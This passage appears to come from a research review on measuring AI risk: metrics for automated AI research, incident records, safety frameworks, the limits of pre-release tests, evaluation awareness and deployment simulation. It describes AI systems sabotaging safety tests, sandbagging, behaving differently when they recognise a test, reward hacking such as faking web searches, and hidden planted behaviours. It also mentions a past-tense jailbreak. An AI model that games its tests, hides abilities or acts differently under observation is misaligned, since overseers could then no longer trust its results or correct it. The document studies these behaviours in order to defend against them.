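| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Use of compute | Split between training, internal use, customers and other work | Moderate to high | High |
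| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Only research tests and staff surveys are both highly feasible and low in sensitivity. The tests measure what AI might be able to do, and the surveys measure what researchers believe it does for them. Evidence on whether people still catch AI's mistakes is harder to collect, and companies have more reason to keep it private. If disclosure stays voluntary, outsiders can expect plenty of test and survey results but little evidence on whether people catch these mistakes.

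All the metrics can mislead when read alone. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, a capital share of 75%. If it spends another $2 billion on chips for a larger training run, the share rises to 80%, even if AI does no more of the research. The breakdown of compute would show that the growth was in training, not internal use. Headcount may hold steady or rise until automation is almost complete, because people become more valuable while AI still depends on them for a few tasks. Staff surveys can miss a task that AI has taken over so thoroughly that researchers no longer think of it as their job.

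Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies also track how many experiments AI agents run and how long they last, the share of code changes that AI writes, error rates, and the kinds of research problems that staff delegate. Companies could keep these figures private for now but record them in a standard format to share with regulators later. Sarma and colleagues doubt that many companies will start alone, since one that publishes a high figure may invite regulation while its rivals publish nothing, so they suggest joint commitments or agreements arranged by governments.

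It is harder to say what value of any metric should cause alarm. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revisit their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, but whether that has happened depends on what one counts. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's statement in early 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. A threshold based on code would have been reached, although according to Sarma and colleagues, people still directed research strategy at the frontier.

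The relationship between automation and speed is also far from a straight line. If AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f)

At 50% automation the work goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times as fast, and at 95% twenty times as fast. The step from 90% to 95% looks small on a chart but doubles the pace. Real gains would be smaller because experiments have to wait for chips. Still, this pattern supports Chan and colleagues' warning that automating the last human task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

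*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises the 14 metrics as lagging proxies that give no clear point at which automation becomes excessive. Chan and colleagues concede much of this, writing that many of their metrics record automation that has already happened and that there may be little time to intervene once the trend looks worrying. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic trip wires because AI has passed many remarkable milestones without any one of them changing policy much. For the overall level of automation, the evidence seems to support little more than a threshold that obliges a company to reassess its plans. Firmer rules can be justified for narrower measures. For example, a company whose checks miss half of all planted sabotage can tell that something is wrong without a theory of accelerating progress.

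Much of this information is about internal use, which Charnock and colleagues want developers to describe in public documents and in private reports to regulators. Permission lists are a good place to start, because any company that lets AI agents act on its systems must already have decided what those agents may do. The written rules may differ from practice, though, if staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. A company that fears government intervention could also understate how much of its work is automated, so outsiders should be able to check the figures.

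### Incidents and near misses

Incident records are useful for every threat model, including those that nobody has written yet. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or lost property. This definition excludes near misses, so they need separate records. If an agent disables a monitoring tool and an engineer happens to notice an hour later, nobody is hurt, but the company learns that its monitoring can fail.

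Before release, almost all records of incidents are in company logs. Afterwards, hospitals, banks, police forces and users hold some of them too. Incident counts are easy to misread because they depend on how much people use a system and how carefully anyone looks for incidents. Suppose a company finds 10 attempts at sabotage in 1 million agent sessions, and a year later finds 20 in 4 million. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 5 per million sessions. If the company also improved its detection during that year, the true rate may have fallen further. A company that reports no incidents should therefore say how it looked for them.

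### What companies have promised to track

Companies would be expected to set out their indicators and thresholds in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The weakest area was risk analysis and evaluation, which covers risk tolerances, key risk indicators and key control indicators. The median score was 17%, and the highest was OpenAI's 28%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most frameworks covered two to four areas of risk, and most gave no reason for leaving out others. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall,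 so companies could improve a good deal without inventing new practices.

Developers can also remove thresholds. According to SaferAI, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, did not include those thresholds.

These scores rate written commitments. A company may do more or less than it promises, and a framework can earn credit for having a threshold even if that threshold is far too high. SaferAI also wrote the criteria it used, which come from Campos and colleagues, and helped write the framework of G42, which came third. This involvement is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it does less to explain why almost every company scored so poorly, particularly as SaferAI published its reasoning for each score.

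Even excellent capability thresholds would not be enough. SaferAI points out that new attack methods, or better software around a model, can make stronger safeguards necessary without any change in the model's capabilities. A framework that tracked only capabilities would not reveal this.

### Who should be told, and when

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did so, unless publication would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases, they would share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. Belfield works out what they could share before a training run starts:

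- when training should begin and end
- how much compute it should use
- what the training data contains, such as biological sequences
- how capable the model should be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how powerful it is and what energy it uses
- how the company protects the cluster, its staff and the model from attack
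- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

Companies already have all of this, so the burden of sharing it should be small. Belfield sees little reason to keep the testing plans from the public, since companies publish similar details after training. The public would learn only whether the company considers its security adequate, while the home government would get the details. If publishing full information about the cluster would help an attacker, only the government would receive it. Belfield weighs the commercial cost of publishing the dates, compute, data and expected capability against the public benefit, but does not decide which is greater. A reasonable compromise would be to give the government exact figures and the public broad ranges.

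Officials can check several of these facts against one another. If a company declared the 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, a 90-day run and only 10^25 FLOP, an official could calculate that the cluster would finish in six days and ask how the company would use it for the other 84. Officials can also use scaling laws, which relate compute and data to a model's performance, to check the expected capability, though less precisely. Advance notice also gives government testers time to free up staff.

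GovAI warned that a company might run fewer tests if it had to report whatever they revealed, and suggested assurances about how the government would use the results, perhaps including some protection from liability. Belfield's last item also helps, because a company that has declared its testing plan before training can't quietly shorten it when early results look bad.

### From one threat model to three indicators

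Suppose a company lets AI agents maintain the code that runs its safety tests. In this threat model, an agent alters a test so that a dangerous skill receives a low score. A reviewer approves the change without understanding it. The company then uses the false score in its release decision and releases a model it would otherwise have held back.

Three of Chan and colleagues' metrics can be adapted to this case. The thresholds below are examples, and a real company would have to justify its own.

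| Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-written changes to test code that went in without human review, each month | Above 1% | Agents lose permission to change test code until staff have reviewed the backlog |
| Share of 200 planted acts of sabotage that the company's checks catch, each quarter | Below 95% | Two people review every change until the checks pass a new trial |
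| Confirmed cases of an agent tampering with a test or hiding that it did so | One | The company postpones release, restores a clean copy of the tests and runs them again |

The company can take the first figure from its code records, and an auditor could verify it there. But that figure would look perfect even if reviewers approved everything unread, so the company also needs to plant some sabotage and measure how much of it reviewers catch. If they catch 180 of the 200 planted changes, the rate is 90% and the second action is due, even though every change had a reviewer.

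The catch rate is also needed to estimate the real number of cases from the confirmed count. Nine confirmed cases suggest about ten real ones if the checks catch 90% of sabotage, and about 18 if they catch 50%. Both estimates assume that an agent's sabotage is as easy to spot as the staff's imitation of it. An agent that hides its changes better than the staff can would leave all three indicators within their thresholds.

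## How far can safety tests before release be trusted?

A test of a dangerous capability is stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. If a model breaks into the copied hospital network in 40 of 100 attempts, it clearly can do so. If it never gets in, the company has learned only that its staff couldn't get the model to do it with the tools and time they had. But a company that wants to release a model will mostly rely on failed attempts.

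### What a low score can mean

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat a model's success on a test as a lower bound on its capability. They argue that tests cannot provide an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do.

On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71% of those flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

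A larger sample would not have revealed this. If the hospital test produces no break-ins in 100 attempts, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 3%, but that limit applies only to the same prompts and tools. A model with a 5% chance of getting in on each independent attempt has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so testers also need to consider how many attempts an attacker could make.

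Small details of marking can also lower a score. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tested its Beam model and 12 others on biology questions. Three of the tests asked for answers in a set format, and some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions. The marking software treated these clear answers as missing, so Reflection removed the sign before marking. Replies that reached the length limit before giving an answer still got no credit. The models answered the knowledge questions without tools, and Reflection left out the 172 virology test questions that needed images.

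Refusals also make test scores harder to interpret. On one test of advanced biology, Beam refused 4.9% of the time and scored 37.9%, or 39.8% with the refusals left out. On three other tests, Reflection counted a refusal as a wrong answer. Beam's weights are public, so users can retrain it to refuse less. The score without refusals may therefore be closer to what a determined user would get, but it is only a rough guide, because the questions Beam refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

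Beam scored 52% on the virology questions, compared with 21.1% for human experts. However, Reflection points out that the test does not directly assess whether a model can carry out laboratory work or help a user do it better.

Finally, a model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have observed this in experiments. Further training on the task may bring out the hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples of good performance. People would have none for a type of attack that no human has discovered.

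### When a low score is good enough

To assess the risk of misuse, testers only need to get more out of a model than an attacker could, which doesn't require finding the limit of what it can do. A developer can give them advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, permission to fine-tune it and the best available scaffolding. If they still can't get the model to break into a hospital network, an amateur criminal probably can't either.

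This argument depends on security, because an attacker who steals the weights has the same advantages as the testers. If the company publishes the weights, any attacker can get them and keep trying for years. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that testers can match a state's resources. They thought it extremely likely that 2024 evaluations would miss important threats or fail to bring out capabilities.

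The argument doesn't work for an AI system that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Such a system might use abilities that no tester found, so it is no longer enough for testers to outperform human attackers. A honeypot, a test that gives the system a chance to do harm while apparently unobserved, can catch it misbehaving but can't show that it is safe.

When companies judge whether it is safe to train a more capable model, they also test for less dangerous skills that may appear before dangerous ones, but the warning may come too late. For example, if a company tests every three months and its models go from finding software flaws to exploiting them in six weeks, both skills could appear between tests. A new training method might also produce both skills at once, in which case even weekly tests would give no advance warning.

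Later evidence supports some of Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 arguments better than others. Their point about upper bounds has held up well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The record on forecasting is less clear. Developers reported in 2025 that some models had set off early-warning alerts, so these tests sometimes work as intended, but the warning may not always come in time.

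Barnett and Thiergart also wrote that more thorough testing could not overcome these limits within the current paradigm of judging a model by its observed behaviour. Researchers have since made some progress by looking inside models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. The result is encouraging, but they had trained the problem into the model themselves, and outside testers rarely have that level of access to a company's model.

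Given this uncertainty, it is sensible to set thresholds with a margin, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend. If the hospital model becomes unacceptable at 50 break-ins in 100, and the company thinks better scaffolding could double the model's score, it should act at 25.

### The gap between tests and real use

Even a test that brings out a model's full ability may be a poor guide to what happens after release, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. Good test scores often overstate how useful a model is in practical work, and safety tests can miss harms that appear only in use.

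Some benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to. For example, a model can score well on multiple-choice questions by finding shortcuts, without having the skill being tested. Others measure something real but don't predict how a model will behave. In one study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also can't try every wording of a request, and some models that refuse a harmful request will answer it when the user puts it in the past tense.

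*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured one version of the gap directly, using six models and eleven tasks in which a seemingly harmless instruction conceals a danger. In one task, an operator asks a robot to clear a knife off a cutting board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. Each model faced the same task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated robot arm. Every setting included the information that revealed the danger.

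The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of episodes in chat and in 47% when they controlled the simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three models with published weights. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%, while the GPT and Claude models showed no measurable increase. DeepSeek's model had looked as safe as the GPT models in chat, so nobody could have told from the chat results which models would choose the dangerous action more often when controlling the arm.

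In 73% of unsafe episodes across all settings, the model had flagged the danger before it acted, so most of these failures didn't come from ignorance. A written test of whether models recognise laboratory and household hazards would therefore have missed much of the problem. Eleven simulated tasks are too few to estimate how often real robots would do harm, but they do show that a good result in chat may not carry over to other uses.

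The existence of an evaluation gap is no longer very controversial. According to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, governments that regulate AI in quite different ways are beginning to agree that there is one.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, could widen the gap. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in current models. The researchers came from LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

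The study collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Both groups included ordinary chats and longer sessions in which a model used tools. Twelve models acted as judges. Each judge read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured the model's performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated it came from a test.

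Li and colleagues summarise the results with AUROC, the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a judge can't raise it by calling everything a test.

The 12 judges scored between 0.76 and 0.89, so the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, put about 89 of every 100 such pairs in the right order. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. In each closed family, the newest model did best:

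| Developer | Oldest model tested | Middle model | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | none | 0.87 |

The comparison covers only two or three models per company, and they differ in more than age. Anthropic's lowest-scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is from its line of small models, so size may explain part of the rise. Still, scores rose in all three families, and the companies have since released more capable models.

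The benchmark covers 13 evaluations, including some that companies use in their own safety reports. For a subset of these, three of the leading judges gave test transcripts an average score above 0.83, where 1 means that every question pointed to a test. Asking about tests may itself raise these scores, so Li and colleagues prefer AUROC for comparing models.

Li and colleagues also found two errors in how researchers measured evaluation awareness. One was asking every model the same questions. An earlier benchmark chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them on every other model, which understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. For each model, EvalDetectBench starts with 20 questions, tries every combination of up to five (21,699 in all) on a fifth of the transcripts, and keeps the combination that works best. A model can look unaware because the tester asked the wrong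 question, so this is another elicitation problem.

The other error came from the real-use transcripts, which different AI models had helped to write. To test whether this mattered, Li and colleagues had six models judge real transcripts from all six. Every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. A judge might therefore seem good or bad at spotting tests because of the writing style of the models in the sample.

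The best solution is to use real transcripts from the judge's own family, but a new model may not have any. Li and colleagues therefore adjust the scores in four steps:

1. Group the real transcripts by the family of the model that wrote them and by whether they are chats or tool-using sessions.
2. Work out how many standard deviations each score lies above or below its group's average.
3. Convert that distance to the scale of the judge's own family.
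4. Combine 90% of the original score with 10% of the converted one.

For example, a transcript that scores 0.6 in a group with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 is half a standard deviation above average. If the judge's own family has an average of 0.4 and the same standard deviation, the converted score is 0.5. The final score moves only a tenth of the way there, to 0.59. The adjustment is small because some groups contain few transcripts. In a check on six models, it brought the results closer to those from own-family transcripts. The scores of 0.76 to 0.89 do not include this adjustment.

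Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that many models recognised tests partly by their format. When real requests looked like exam questions and test questions looked like casual chat, the AUROC of one Gemma model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best open model in that experiment reached only 0.622. Many of EvalDetectBench's tests are short questions and many of its real transcripts are coding sessions, so format may have raised its judges' scores too. If so, testers could make some tests harder to recognise by changing their format.

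Li and colleagues also tell the judges what to look for. They regard the result as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That is plausible, but it assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test. A model that hides its abilities in other tests could also hide its ability to spot tests.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

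Recognition makes a test less reliable only if the model acts on it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. The rate that testers observe is:

real rate × share of tests the model does not recognise

Consider a model that misbehaves in 5% of cases, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it fails to recognise 20% of tests, it will misbehave in 5% × 20% = 1% of them. Testing would then understate the true rate by a factor of five, but 300 independent tests would still have a 95% chance of catching at least one case. If the model recognised every test, running more tests would not reveal the misbehaviour.

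Real models can respond to recognising a test in different ways. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. In a test of ability, it might hold back or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

The strongest evidence that test awareness affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that change the awareness but not the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes two of them. Abdelnabi and Salem altered test awareness inside several models and found that safety-related behaviour changed, though by different amounts and in different directions. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning changed how often the models acted covertly. These results show that awareness can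 affect behaviour, at least when researchers manipulate it.

The effect of suspecting a test is harder to measure when nobody intervenes. In Alt's robot study, models' written reasoning showed that they suspected a test in 19% of episodes where they gave a single answer and 6% where they controlled the robot step by step. Early versions of the tasks had aroused more suspicion, so Alt put one or two routine jobs before each dangerous one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. If this pattern is general, simulations will make robots look safer than they are.

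But a difference of that size could arise even if suspicion had no effect, because models suspected a test more often in the single-answer settings, where they also acted more safely. For example, a model might be unsafe in 20% of 440 single-answer episodes and 70% of 220 step-by-step episodes, whether or not it suspected a test. If it suspected a test at the rates Alt found, about 27% of the episodes where it suspected a test would be unsafe, compared with 38% of the rest.

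Alt concluded that awareness of being tested did not appear to influence outcomes systematically, and one episode shows why it might not. An operator asked for a mixture that would release chlorine gas. DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour, and did so. The evidence from the other models is more limited because the GPT models rarely showed their reasoning and Claude's appeared only in summary.

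Nayan and colleagues found no simple pattern across open models either. They gave 35 models harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Because compliance fell in both cases, the models don't seem to have been behaving well only for the grader. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

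They also compared models' results across several kinds of experiment, including how well models spotted tests, whether their behaviour changed with the framing, and how they responded when their internal activations were altered. Only 1 of the 15 correlations between these results was statistically significant. A model's score for spotting tests, such as an AUROC of 0.89, is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether, or by how much, to adjust the rate of misbehaviour measured in its safety tests.

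Testers also can't rely on models to say when they have noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that six open models internally represented the difference between tests and real use, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a test of honesty gave no sign of it. On individual prompts, the internal signal barely matched what the model wrote. When models do mention being tested, it may not matter much, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that such statements by reasoning models had little effect on their behaviour.

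Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. This was reasonable, since nobody knew how to correct the results and publishing them could have given false reassurance. But an evaluator who waits for the model to mention the test will miss models that notice it without saying so.

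Li and colleagues want developers to report how easily a model can recognise each test, alongside the safety results. Measuring how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour would be even more useful. Nayan and colleagues do this by running the same task in two versions, one of which looks more like a test, and taking the difference between the results. Suppose a model breaks into a server without permission in 1% of obvious tests and 6% of tests that resemble a customer's job. The company should base its decision on the 6%, and treat that as a minimum if the model might have recognised some of the more realistic tests. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did in its simulated deployments, is one way to make the realistic version more convincing.

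## How can problems that nobody has named be found before release?

Replaying real conversations can also uncover misbehaviour that a company never thought to test for, because users get into situations that no test writer would invent. If a new model misbehaves in one of them, the evidence is in its reply even if nobody has a name for the fault, but someone still has to notice it.

### Simulating a release

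Williams and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, pick a user's message in each, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.
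4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

For example, a user may have asked the old model for help with a tax form, objected to its answer and asked again. The new model would see that exchange and answer the second request. The simulation stops after that answer because longer simulations brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

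The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may behave differently in the excluded conversations, especially in chats they don't want OpenAI to keep.

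The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation, and registered new forecasts after release but before any of them had looked at the real results. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

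### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's older method uses prompts that have made its models misbehave, and compares how often each new model fails on them. Williams and colleagues compared this method with simulation on harmful content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the older method did so in 7 (54%). When they included the other behaviours, for which the older method has no scores, simulation was right 84% of the time.

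Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremist content. The older method found no failures of this kind in any of the four models, so it could not predict a change in either direction. Leaving out those three cases would make simulation's lead much smaller, with 9 out of 10 correct against 7 out of 10 for the older method. But it is fair to count them, because the real rates did change and the older method missed it.

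Predicting the actual rates is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. Some forecasts were much worse than that, as these examples show:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
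|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It predicted that the behaviour would become less common, but it became three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

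A company could skip the simulation and assume that every rate will stay the same. Simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely moved, which makes "no change" hard to beat. Eleven behaviours had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and simulation was more accurate for 8 of those. Their explanation is reasonable, but before release the company doesn't know which rates will change, so it can't tell which forecasts to trust.

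To find the source of the errors, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on real conversations that people had had with it. Because the conversations were real, any difference from the real rates had to come from the artificial setting. That setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the software it used to generate replies differed from the software that serves real users, and has since fixed this.

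Better software would not remove all the uncertainty, because the rates of behaviours also change after release. A typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions while people are using it.

### The case of calculator hacking

At release, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. The harm is usually small, although a user might trust an answer more because the model seemed to have looked it up. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) that the researchers knew of in the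 ChatGPT conversations from these four releases.

Probably nobody would have written a test for this behaviour in advance. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is the study's best evidence that a company can find a problem nobody has named.

This evidence is limited, though, because the researchers already knew what there was to find. The behaviour, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was also easy to come across. According to OpenAI, it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

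The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. There may have been nothing to find, but if the auditor cannot recognise a fault, it will miss it both before and after release. The check in the fifth step is therefore less independent than it looks. User complaints are a better check on the auditor because users don't share its blind spots.

Calculator hacking also shows that finding a fault is easier than measuring how often it occurs. An auditor can discover a behaviour from a few clear examples, but a forecast is accurate only if the simulation produces the behaviour at the right rate. A company could therefore reasonably act on a behaviour discovered this way while giving little weight to its estimated rate.

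### What old conversations can't reveal

A simulation can only replay requests people have already made. If the company lets its next model make phone calls, no old conversation will contain a request to call someone's bank. People also change what they ask once they learn that a model has improved. The GPT-5 models were similar enough for this to matter little, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a sudden change in what a model can do.

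OpenAI says it also can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people sent one message each, a fault at that rate would occur 2,500 times. The same limit applies to dangerous skills that only an expert attacker would bring out, because a random sample of conversations includes few such attackers. OpenAI therefore still relies on red teams and targeted tests for rare but severe risks.

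Some harms don't appear in any single conversation, so the graders, who look at one reply at a time, can miss them. Suppose a model gives 100,000 savers the same sensible advice to move their money out of a weak bank. Each reply would pass, but the withdrawals together might make the bank collapse. Several AI agents could likewise divide up a harmful task so that each agent's part looks innocent.

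The auditor may also fail to recognise misbehaviour that it observes. The graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they may miss more of it if future models reason less openly.

Agents are difficult to simulate even when the task is familiar, because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the company is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.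 This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Only developers have recent private conversations, but outsiders can try a weaker version of this method using public ones. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Forecasts this accurate can help an independent evaluator decide where to look, but they aren't accurate enough to dispute a company's figures.

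### Asking experts and AI agents to probe

Companies can look for problems before users run into them. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods that older industries use to help experts think of failures they would otherwise miss. In a hazard and operability study, a group goes through a system part by part and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less".

Suppose a hospital plans to let an AI agent order its drugs. Given the word "No", the group would ask what would happen if the agent stopped ordering and told nobody. Given "More", they might consider the agent ordering ten times the usual amount because it has read a rumour of a shortage. The group doesn't have to list either failure beforehand, but it must know how the system is supposed to work, which is a problem for a general-purpose model because it has no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues add that engineers developed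 these methods for bounded, predictable systems, and that complex interactions can strain them.

AI agents can try far more situations than a group of experts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes two tools, Petri and Bloom, in which agents put a model through many long, varied scenarios. It also describes a related approach that trains "investigator" models to find prompts that bring out unwanted behaviour. With these methods, testers have less need to think of the exact situation, but they still need some idea of which behaviour is unwanted.

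In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such searches by building 56 models with hidden behaviours and having an automated investigator look for those behaviours. The investigator did best when it could have other models write a wide range of prompts. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which was easier to find in models that had learned it from artificial documents than in models that had learned it from demonstrations. Training the models to resist detection made the behaviour harder still to find.

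This is the positive control that Kaur recommends for fixed tests, applied to an open search. Companies can use it to compare search tools, but the scores may be too high because faults that arise by accident in training could be stranger than the ones people plant.

Some behaviours appear only in situations that an auditor would never think to try. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training a limited share of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, to see whether the model already had it in hidden form. In one comparison, training 10% of the weights distinguished hidden behaviours from ones the model lacked, while training too few weights or all of them did not.

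The method worked on models with planted behaviours and also revealed some behaviours that had arisen naturally in openly available models. An auditor doesn't need to guess what triggers a behaviour, but does need to name it and supply examples. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Learning from users and near misses

Another approach is to look for people's reactions to a fault instead of the fault. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then assess whether the model had caused this. One user had felt a strong earthquake, and ChatGPT repeatedly replied that there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. Another made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the code ChatGPT wrote deleted all of their data when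 they ran it.

Nobody had told the judges which failures to expect, but they did need a cue, the change in mood, and a standard of good behaviour. The cue is fairly weak, since conversations that turned sour were only about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules. If one conversation in ten turned sour, they would contain only about a fifth of all violations. The cue would also work badly for a model like the sycophantic GPT-4o, because its users were often pleased with it.

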